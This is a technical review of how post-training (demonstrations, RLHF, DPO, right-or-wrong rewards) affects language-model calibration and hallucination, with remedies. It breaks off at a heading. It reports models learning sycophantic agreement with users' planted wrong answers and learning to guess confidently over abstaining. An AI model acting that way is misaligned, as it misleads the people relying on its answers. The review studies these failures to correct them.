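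Refusals fell even more sharply. The model refused 214 biographies when its other training answers contained only known claims, 13 when half the claims were known and 4 when none were. Kang and colleagues' finding suggests a likely explanation. The model cannot learn to refuse unfamiliar questions if some unfamiliar training examples end in a refusal and others state facts it does not know.

Training on rewritten answers also made the model refuse more questions it should have answered. On a test that mixes real questions with questions about invented things, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% when trained on the original answers. It also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%, as calculated from the published scores. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't call for factual accuracy.

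Kang and colleagues avoided rewriting by training the model with a reward for each true fact and a penalty for each false one. A separate reward model predicted these scores, but it had the same weakness as the model it scored. If its unfamiliar training examples had high scores, it gave high scores to unfamiliar claims. They corrected this by training the reward model on answers sampled from the same base model, whose answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false and so had low scores. The share of true facts in biographies was 47% after demonstration training, 53% with an ordinary reward model and 64% with the corrected one.

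The evidence on long answers points in the same direction as the short-answer experiments, but it comes from a few models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and mostly from descriptions of a single person or thing. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the benefit of rewritten demonstrations lasts through later preference training or RLVR.

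## Checking confidence after demonstration training

Researchers who compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions (models trained to follow instructions, usually with demonstrations first) often find the tuned versions overconfident on multiple-choice tests. They find this even though demonstration training uses the same loss as pretraining and so should in principle preserve calibration.

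On such tests, researchers can read token confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, did this for three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three tests. After tuning, the ECE of token confidence was higher in all nine combinations of model pair and test. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it rose from 0.012 to 0.223 while accuracy stayed at about 60%. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine. On grade-school science questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. Tuning raised both kinds of confidence, which worsened calibration where confidence had been about right and often improved it where confidence had been too low.

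These comparisons can't show which training stage raised the confidence, because developers often add preference training before they release a tuned model. Comparing the base model Pythia with Dolly, a version fine-tuned on instruction-following data, is a more direct test. On questions about cause and effect, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.13 for the 7-billion-parameter Pythia and 0.36 for the matching Dolly. Demonstration training doesn't always worsen calibration. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that it left Mistral 7B's calibration on MMLU intact.

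### Calibrated on the demonstrations, overconfident elsewhere

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, isolated demonstration training by training Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B themselves on three collections of instructions and answers: Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenHermes. Afterwards, ECE on MMLU was between 0.07 and 0.13 for Mistral, between 0.04 and 0.11 for Llama, and about 0.35 for Gemma. Llama's ECE was three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes, so calibration depends a good deal on the choice of demonstrations.

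In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and five others then tested whether the effect extends to other languages. They trained similar models on demonstrations in widely used languages and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The table gives the average ECE.

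| Model | Base | After training on OpenHermes | After training on Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, too little to justify the increase in confidence. In Yoruba, which was absent from the demonstrations, confidence rose with no change in accuracy. Results were less uniform on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose for Gemma and Llama but fell for Mistral, from 0.150 to about 0.13.

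Both papers explain the overconfidence by the difference between the demonstrations and the test, since a multiple-choice exam is unlike most demonstrations. The papers support this with a bound that Oh and colleagues proved in 2024 for models that handle both images and text:

$$\text{error on new questions} \;\le\; \text{error on demonstrations} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}$$

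Here error is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and those of an ideal calibrated model. The model's internal representation of the text has $d$ features, and $\Delta$ is the error that would remain with the best single set of weights for both kinds of question. The smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, shrinks as the features become more alike. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features more alike, which would loosen the bound and allow a larger error on new questions.

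The bound is more useful as an intuition than as a prediction. With each feature scaled to a variance of 1, $\sigma_{\min}$ can't exceed 1, so the second term is at least $d$, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, but the error on the left can't exceed 2. The increase in confidence in Yoruba is better evidence for the explanation.

Calibration can also worsen on questions of the same kind as the demonstrations, which this explanation doesn't cover. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and varied the share of questions the model could already answer. Calibration was worse when that share was higher, both on other OpenBookQA questions and on different tests. When the model trained on questions it could already answer, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence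 continued to rise. Its average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

The likely reason is overfitting. A model that has learned to answer every training question correctly can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, and its confidence on those questions is justified. On new questions of the same kind, it is just as confident but still makes mistakes. This is less of a risk in pretraining because most of the text is new to the model.

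Following the advice to remove demonstrations that contain unknown facts protects what the model knows, but it leaves in the known examples, which Wang and colleagues associate with overconfidence. They also found that deleting a quarter of the known examples was an unreliable remedy, since it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. A developer can instead keep the known examples and limit how confident the model becomes on them.

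### Label smoothing

Ordinary cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, β, and divides it evenly among all the options. With four options and β = 0.1, the correct option's target is 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each wrong option's is 0.025. The loss becomes

$$-\,0.925\,\ln p_{\text{correct}} \;-\; 0.025 \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ln p$$

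Suppose the model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.925 to 0.997 and lowers each of the other three from 0.025 to 0.001. Training with the ordinary loss encourages this change because the loss falls from 0.078 to 0.003, but training with the smoothed loss reverses it because that loss rises from 0.35 to 0.52. In a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 256,000 in Gemma 2, so the correct token's target is almost exactly 0.9.

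In the 2025 experiments, Huang and colleagues found that smoothing with β = 0.1 reduced ECE on MMLU for all nine combinations of model and training data. The smallest reductions came after training on Alpaca, where Mistral's ECE fell from 0.134 to 0.094. After training on OpenHermes, ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.014 for Mistral and from 0.353 to 0.016 for Gemma. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. In the multilingual study, smoothing brought every model's ECE on GlobalMMLU to between 0.032 and 0.046, close to the base models' values. It did so even though the demonstrations were in only a few of the languages.

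Smoothing works well for such a simple change, but it discourages high confidence everywhere rather than teaching the model which of its answers are doubtful. It therefore can't help a model that is already underconfident, and Huang and colleagues warn that heavy smoothing can reduce accuracy. Smoothing also did less for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters than for the 8-billion version. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small internal representation, which limits how far a model can concentrate its probability on one token and so leaves less overconfidence to correct.

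Smoothing also needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. For a batch of 8,192 tokens on Gemma 2 2B, a standard implementation used 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that used 1,164 MB.

Wang and colleagues apply smoothing, or a similar penalty on confidence, only to examples the model already knows. Their method, CogCalib, counts an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which is updated as the model learns. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining accuracy. The method suits training sets that mix familiar and new material, but it requires held-out questions for adjusting the threshold.

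### Does the chat format cause the overconfidence?

Instruction tuning usually introduces a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model (the "assistant"). Most earlier studies tested tuned models with the template and base models without it, so the template could have caused some of the difference. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effects of tuning and the template on MMLU, using six pairs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The ECE values below are averages calculated from their published results.

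| Model and prompt | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.062 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 0.193 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 0.220 |

The template increased ECE in all six models, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the total rise. Most of the rise comes from the training, which in these released models may include more than demonstrations.

The researchers then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each tuned model a question with each of its four options in turn as the answer. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

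All three measures were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16, 18 and 27 percentage points. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one is correct. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. On GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model tested, confidence was 8 to 22 percentage points higher for the assistant's answers.

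Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. But their experiment doesn't fully isolate ownership, because they also changed the wording, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

The proposed remedy needs no retraining. After the model answers, the developer copies the answer into a new user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. The table shows the average ECE on MMLU for each way of asking.

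| Model and position of the answer | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer removed much of the difference between the tuned models and the base model, but the tuned models were still poorly calibrated. The test design also favours the remedy, because three of every four answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence on every answer would probably have reduced ECE. A developer should check the remedy on answers the model gives itself, and use AUROC to see whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

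### Finding the cause in a particular model

A developer who finds that a tuned model is overconfident can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can test the model saved after demonstration training and before any preference training.

| What to compare | What to keep the same | Likely cause if the second is more overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and tuned model | Questions and plain prompt | Demonstration training |
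| Tuned model with a plain prompt and with the chat template | Questions and wording | Chat template |
| Answer in the user's message and in the assistant's turn | Question, answer and wording of the confidence question | Ownership bias |
| Questions like the demonstrations and questions unlike them | Tuned model and prompt | Calibration that doesn't carry over |

The first comparison can mislead if the two models differ in how they begin a reply. He and colleagues separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format:

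$$p(\text{reply}) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{format}) \times p(\text{format})$$

Suppose a base model starts its reply with an option letter 20% of the time, and chooses C in 70% of those cases. The raw probability of C is 0.14, which looks like severe underconfidence, but the model's confidence that C is the answer is 0.7. The developer should therefore divide each letter's probability by the total probability of all the option letters, or put a few solved examples in the prompt. In He and colleagues' tests, solved examples made base models answer with a letter and brought their confidence close to their accuracy. The same examples hardly changed the overconfidence of tuned models.

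For the last comparison, the developer needs to set aside, before training, some questions from the same source as the demonstrations. If the model is calibrated on these but overconfident on other tests, more varied demonstrations may help, and label smoothing is worth trying. If it is overconfident on both, overfitting is more likely. The developer can confirm this by measuring accuracy and average confidence on the held-out questions at regular intervals during training, and can stop training when accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising.

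## Preference training: why it makes models overconfident and how to correct it

Preference training can make a model overconfident in two ways. The training objective concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, and reward models tend to give higher scores to confidently worded answers.

### What the RLHF objective does to probabilities

RLHF does not maximise the reward alone, because the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after demonstration training:

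$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r - \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

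$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the odds between two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their rewards.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first has a reward 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. The odds in favor of the first answer grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1.5 to 11.1, and the split becomes about 92/8. Developers usually train reward models so that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$ when the rewards differ by $g$, so a gap of 0.2 means the rater would pick the first answer only 55% of the time. With β = 1, the same gap would move the split only to 65/35.

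In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the general effect "preference collapse", meaning that the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the share of people who prefer it would justify.

The formula contains no term for truth, so the effect on calibration depends on what the reward gap tracks. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 across many questions with two possible answers, where the model assigns 60% probability to the answer it rates likelier and that answer is right 60% of the time.

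| Answer that gets the extra 0.2 | Average confidence in the top answer | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60% | 60% |
| The model's favourite | 92% | 60% |
| The other answer | 83% | 40% |
| The correct answer | 88% | 100% |

A reward that always favoured the correct answer would leave the model underconfident. Real reward models penalise some errors but not others, and their scores also depend on fluency, length and tone.

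The formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size, because it describes the optimum and developers usually stop training before reaching it. A network also can't adjust its answers to each prompt independently. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it learns to concentrate probability on one answer in general, and then does so on multiple-choice questions too, whether or not the option it favors is right.

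DPO starts from the same objective. For each pair, its loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where σ is the logistic function used above and Δ measures how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes. If 100 raters judged a pair and 55 chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = 0.2. But most pairs have only one judgement, which affects the loss in the same way as a unanimous vote, so Δ can keep growing as long as training continues. This doesn't explain why DPO would do more harm than demonstrations, since cross-entropy on a single demonstration also keeps falling as the model becomes more certain.

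### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Sharpening would happen even if the reward model ignored tone. Separately, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers that claim high confidence.

They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They explained the confidence scale in the prompt and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of each answer. They tested a reward model built for RLHF and a DPO-trained model, whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

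| Comparison | Which answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no confidence scores | Usually the chosen one |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | The rejected one far more often than before |
| The same chosen answer with high and with low confidence | Consistently the one with high confidence |
| The same rejected answer with high and with low confidence | Consistently the one with high confidence |

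The last comparison is the clearest because the two texts differ only in the confidence score and the answer is poor. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely include confidence scores, so a reward model can learn little about when high confidence is justified. It may treat a high score as a sign of quality. The experiment doesn't test ordinary phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", which may have a weaker effect.

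They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The effect on stated confidence depended on whether the training prompts asked for it. Average confidence can be estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, assuming the model is overconfident at every level. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this gives an average of 93% before PPO and 94% after ordinary PPO. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the same reward model scored the responses. Average confidence then rose to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so the stated scores were almost useless for spotting errors.

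Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of test and prompting style. The estimated average confidence rose in all 12, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but ECE usually fell because accuracy rose by more. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while average confidence stayed near 100%.

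### The early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, while its models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated. A simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

Temperature, *T*, controls how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Raising it above 1 flattens them by taking each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Kadavath and colleagues used *T* = 2.5, which would turn a 92/8 split into about 73/27.

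The RLHF formula suggests that a single temperature can be enough when rewards are proportional to the reference model's log-probabilities. If $r = c\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the trained probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+c/\beta}$, so a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ restores the reference model exactly. Real rewards don't follow this pattern closely, and no temperature can restore the original order once training has put a different answer first.

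OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU. The pretrained model's ECE was 0.007, and it rose to 0.074 after further training. The plots compare the model only before and after all of that training, so they can't show how much of the increase came from RLHF.

Later in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that when models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, were asked to state their confidence, it was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE. This is compatible with Leng and colleagues' results, because stated confidence can be inflated and still be closer to accuracy than heavily sharpened probabilities are.

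### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that demonstration training generally worsened calibration, but RLHF produced no significant further change, even after more epochs. They trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca demonstrations, then ran PPO for three epochs with a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers. They measured ECE on next-token prediction, on names in Wikipedia text and on MMLU.

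However, their RLHF run used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In the same study, LoRA greatly reduced the harm from demonstration training. The lack of further damage may therefore be due more to LoRA limiting how much the model could change than to RLHF itself.

Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result when they compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained on demonstrations, and one trained on demonstrations and then with DPO. They measured confidence by how much repeated samples agreed. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since cross-entropy rewards calibrated probabilities and DPO's loss doesn't.

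Huang and colleagues followed a longer sequence in September 2026, using Tülu 3, an openly documented set of training stages for Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects. The models always picked the most probable next token. The study counts a "confident error" when two conditions hold:

- the answer doesn't match any accepted name for the correct one
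- the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95

The denominator is all questions. The fourth column below uses only the confident answers and is calculated from the published figures.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.2% |
| After demonstrations | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
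| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, which is the figure the paper emphasises. But confident right answers nearly quadrupled too, so the chance that a confident answer was wrong roughly tripled. On that measure demonstrations and DPO did about equal harm, adding 3.8 and 3.6 percentage points. (RLVR also added to the problem, for reasons that belong with right-or-wrong rewards.)

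The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give the whole answer a probability of 0.86, so a model with accurate probabilities could be wrong on up to 14% of three-token answers that barely pass. The table is good evidence of a change between stages, but weaker evidence of how overconfident the final model is.

Huang and colleagues checked several other explanations:

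- **Wrong marking.** Two annotators examined 500 confident errors from released models and confirmed 493 as false.
- **Answer length.** Average length stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens throughout the Tülu 3 stages, with the base model's answers slightly shorter. In a similar sequence for Mistral 7B, demonstrations taught the model to answer in sentences, and confident errors fell from 186 to 13 because ordinary connecting words lowered the average probability. They then rose to 655 after DPO, although the answers were even longer.
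- **Certainty about the first token.** Its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell at every Tülu 3 stage. The spread was roughly that of 38 equally likely tokens in the base model, 17 after demonstrations, 9 after DPO and 7 after RLVR. This avoids the effect of length, but it is less informative for the Mistral models that answer in sentences, where the first token may just be "The".
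- **Prompt format.** On three other released models, confident errors with a bare question were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The bare question nevertheless removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3.

The prompt test doesn't support the paper's claim that changes in the weights account for most of the effect. The test is also confounded, because the base models' prompt had an instruction and two solved examples, and the bare prompt had neither. The tuned Qwen3 8B makes 35 times as many confident errors as its base model in one of the paper's tables and 10 times as many in another, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any of the multiples.

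Together, the later studies make it likely that DPO adds to overconfidence after demonstration training, at least when it updates the whole model. They leave unclear how much PPO adds, and they cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at separate training stages.

The sharpening also weakens a common way to detect errors, which is to check whether repeated samples agree. Huang and colleagues drew ten random samples for each question with a confident error, and about 68% of the errors stayed the same across samples. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned models. A developer who relies on agreement between samples should test whether it still detects errors after preference training.

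### Does preference training make models state more falsehoods?

A model can become more overconfident and still hallucinate less. In the two-answer example, a model that samples from its 60/40 probabilities is wrong 48% of the time. If training sharpens the split to 92/8 in favour of the same answer, the model becomes badly overconfident, but it is wrong only 42% of the time because it picks its better guess more often.

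Hallucination increases when raters reward behaviour that adds false claims, such as guessing or giving more detail. If a model would say "I don't know" 30% of the time before training, and a specific guess has a reward 0.2 higher, training at β = 0.1 reduces the abstentions to about 5%. Similarly, a longer biography may contain ten extra claims, half of them false, and a rater who doesn't check them may still prefer it.

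Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the usual sequence of demonstrations and preference training often led to more false claims. They traced the problem partly to demonstrations with unfamiliar facts and partly to rewards that favoured longer, more detailed answers. To correct it, they added preference pairs for requests for facts that ranked the more factually accurate answer higher. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as one trained in the usual way and scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore, which measures the share of claims that a reference source supports.

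Kang and colleagues' corrected reward model for biographies had a similar benefit. Preference training can thus reduce hallucination if accuracy determines which answer is preferred. This requires checking claims, which ordinary raters rarely have time to do.

Preference training can also teach sycophancy. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, RLHF raises the probability of agreement even when the user is wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether this also harms calibration by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on questions that came with a planted wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording.

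After 750 training steps, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no clear loss of calibration. Even a clear loss could not have been attributed to agreement alone, because the training also rewarded confident wording.

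Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts sampled beforehand. The test may also have missed an effect, because the MMLU questions had no planted answers. A model could have learned to agree with users and still kept the same probabilities when nobody suggested an answer. Testing calibration with and without a user's suggestion would distinguish these explanations.

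### Correcting the overconfidence

The remedies change different kinds of confidence and have different requirements, so the choice depends on where the developer plans to use the confidence.

| Remedy | When | What it needs | Confidence it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | After training | Some labelled questions | Token |
| PPO-M | Before and during RLHF | Preference pairs with added confidence scores | Stated |
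| PPO-C | During RLHF | Prompts that ask for confidence | Stated |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | After preference training | Labelled questions from the intended field | Token |

**Temperature scaling** chooses the value of *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on questions held back from training. It doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same when the model always picks that answer. According to Xiao and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found it the most effective way to calibrate language models, though they also cite work suggesting that it may be less effective than first reported. Its main limitation is that it uses one temperature for every question. If training made the model far too confident about medicine and only slightly too confident about history, a temperature fitted to both will correct too little for medicine and too much for history.

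Matrix scaling is more flexible and can correct more of the miscalibration. It recomputes the probabilities of the four options from all four original values, using 20 adjustable numbers instead of one. Sahoo fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on 800. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, because matrix scaling can change which option is most probable. The method suits fixed answer options but not free text.

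**PPO-M**, one of two methods from Leng and colleagues, retrains the reward model before RLHF. It makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each chosen and rejected answer. The reward model then learns to score the high-confidence copy higher if the answer was chosen, and the low-confidence copy higher if it was rejected. Leng and colleagues also adapted this loss to DPO.

**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training software uses its score. The software removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

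$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 with a stated confidence of 0.9 ends up with 1.9. An answer that scores 0.5 ends up with 0.1 at the same confidence, but with 0.9 at a stated confidence of 0.1.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

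| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both methods reduced ECE with little effect on accuracy. Answer quality on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, also changed little, with scores of 8.00 for ordinary PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C. The models stated lower confidence overall, but AUROC was no better than after ordinary PPO, so their stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

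The design of the rewards may explain part of this. Both methods tie confidence to whether an answer scores well rather than whether it is true. PPO-C also rewards extremes because its bonus is linear in $s$. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the model maximizes its expected bonus by stating 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, it would do best by stating its real chance of being right.

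**Calibration-aware fine-tuning**, from Xiao and colleagues, further trains a model that has already had preference training. It uses questions and correct answers from the field in which people will use the model, such as medical exam questions. In their tests, this greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones. Across several models and preference methods, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065.

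Xiao and colleagues also give a condition under which calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. In principle, this is possible if the model's accuracy is below a threshold, defined as the highest accuracy that training could produce in a perfectly calibrated version of the model. If the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but one with 65% would have to give up either some accuracy or some calibration. They find that models are typically below the threshold after preference training and can cross it when a developer fine-tunes them hard for accuracy. For models that have crossed it, they add a penalty to the training loss. The training software sorts questions into bins by confidence and penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

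The condition is of limited use because it defines the threshold by the best result that training could achieve, which is hard to calculate in advance. It also applies only to what fine-tuning can produce, since giving every answer the same confidence can always bring ordinary ECE to zero. A practical approach is to track ECE on held-out questions, as in demonstration training, and add the penalty when ECE starts to rise while accuracy is still improving.

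Developers who use DPO can also limit the sharpening during training. Huang and colleagues cap how much the model can gain by widening the margin between two answers, and they set a lower cap where the reference model is less certain. After one epoch on Mistral 7B, the cap removed only 2.4% of confident errors, because few margins had reached it. After eight epochs, it removed 35%, and accuracy was 47.6% instead of 43.8%. ECE still rose from 0.279 after the first epoch to 0.332 after the eighth. Stopping after one or two epochs gives most of the same protection.

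Temperature scaling is the sensible first step when only software will read the model's confidence, because it takes little compute and leaves the model itself unchanged. It won't correct a percentage that the model writes in its answer. If users will see that percentage, the developer should check AUROC as well as ECE before and after preference training to catch a model that claims 95% for everything, which needs a different reward.

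## Training on right-or-wrong rewards: why it teaches guessing

RLVR with a binary correctness reward gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning relied on such rewards, and *RL-ARC* (2026) still describes them as a standard choice. They have made models much better at mathematics and programming, but they never reward abstention, and they tend to raise a model's confidence by more than its accuracy.

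### A guess always has the higher expected reward

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, its expected reward is *p* for answering and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero, even for a random guess at a birthday, where *p* is 1/365.

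Kalai and colleagues prove this for whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers being right. They assume that the grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one answer on a finite list of plausible ones. The probabilities that the listed answers are right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one is above zero, and that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The argument also covers models that can search the web. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, that guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

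The proof shows which behaviour is best under the reward, but not how quickly training produces it. The gain from guessing is only *p*, which is less than 0.003 for the birthday. How strongly a training run discourages abstention depends on the algorithm and the mix of questions.

### Training rewards and model selection

Scoring by accuracy can favour guessing both in training and when a developer decides which model to keep. Kalai and colleagues focus on the latter. They compare a model that signals uncertainty correctly with an otherwise similar one that always guesses when unsure. The model that guesses scores higher on accuracy, and developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, as well as which model to release.

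A developer can train a model with one score and evaluate it with another. Vempala doesn't separate the two in a 2025 talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He observes that evaluations give "I don't know" the same mark as an error, and concludes that post-training (all the training after pretraining) penalises them equally, which doesn't follow. A developer who rewards abstention in training may still discard the resulting model for its lower accuracy, and a better benchmark doesn't change a training run that still uses the old reward.

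A developer can tell whether the training reward or model selection is causing the guessing by measuring how often models abstain on a fixed set of questions. If the training reward is responsible, the abstention rate falls from one saved copy of the model to the next within a single run. If selection is responsible, the candidate models differ in how often they abstain, and the developer keeps choosing the ones that abstain least.

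### One GRPO step with eight samples

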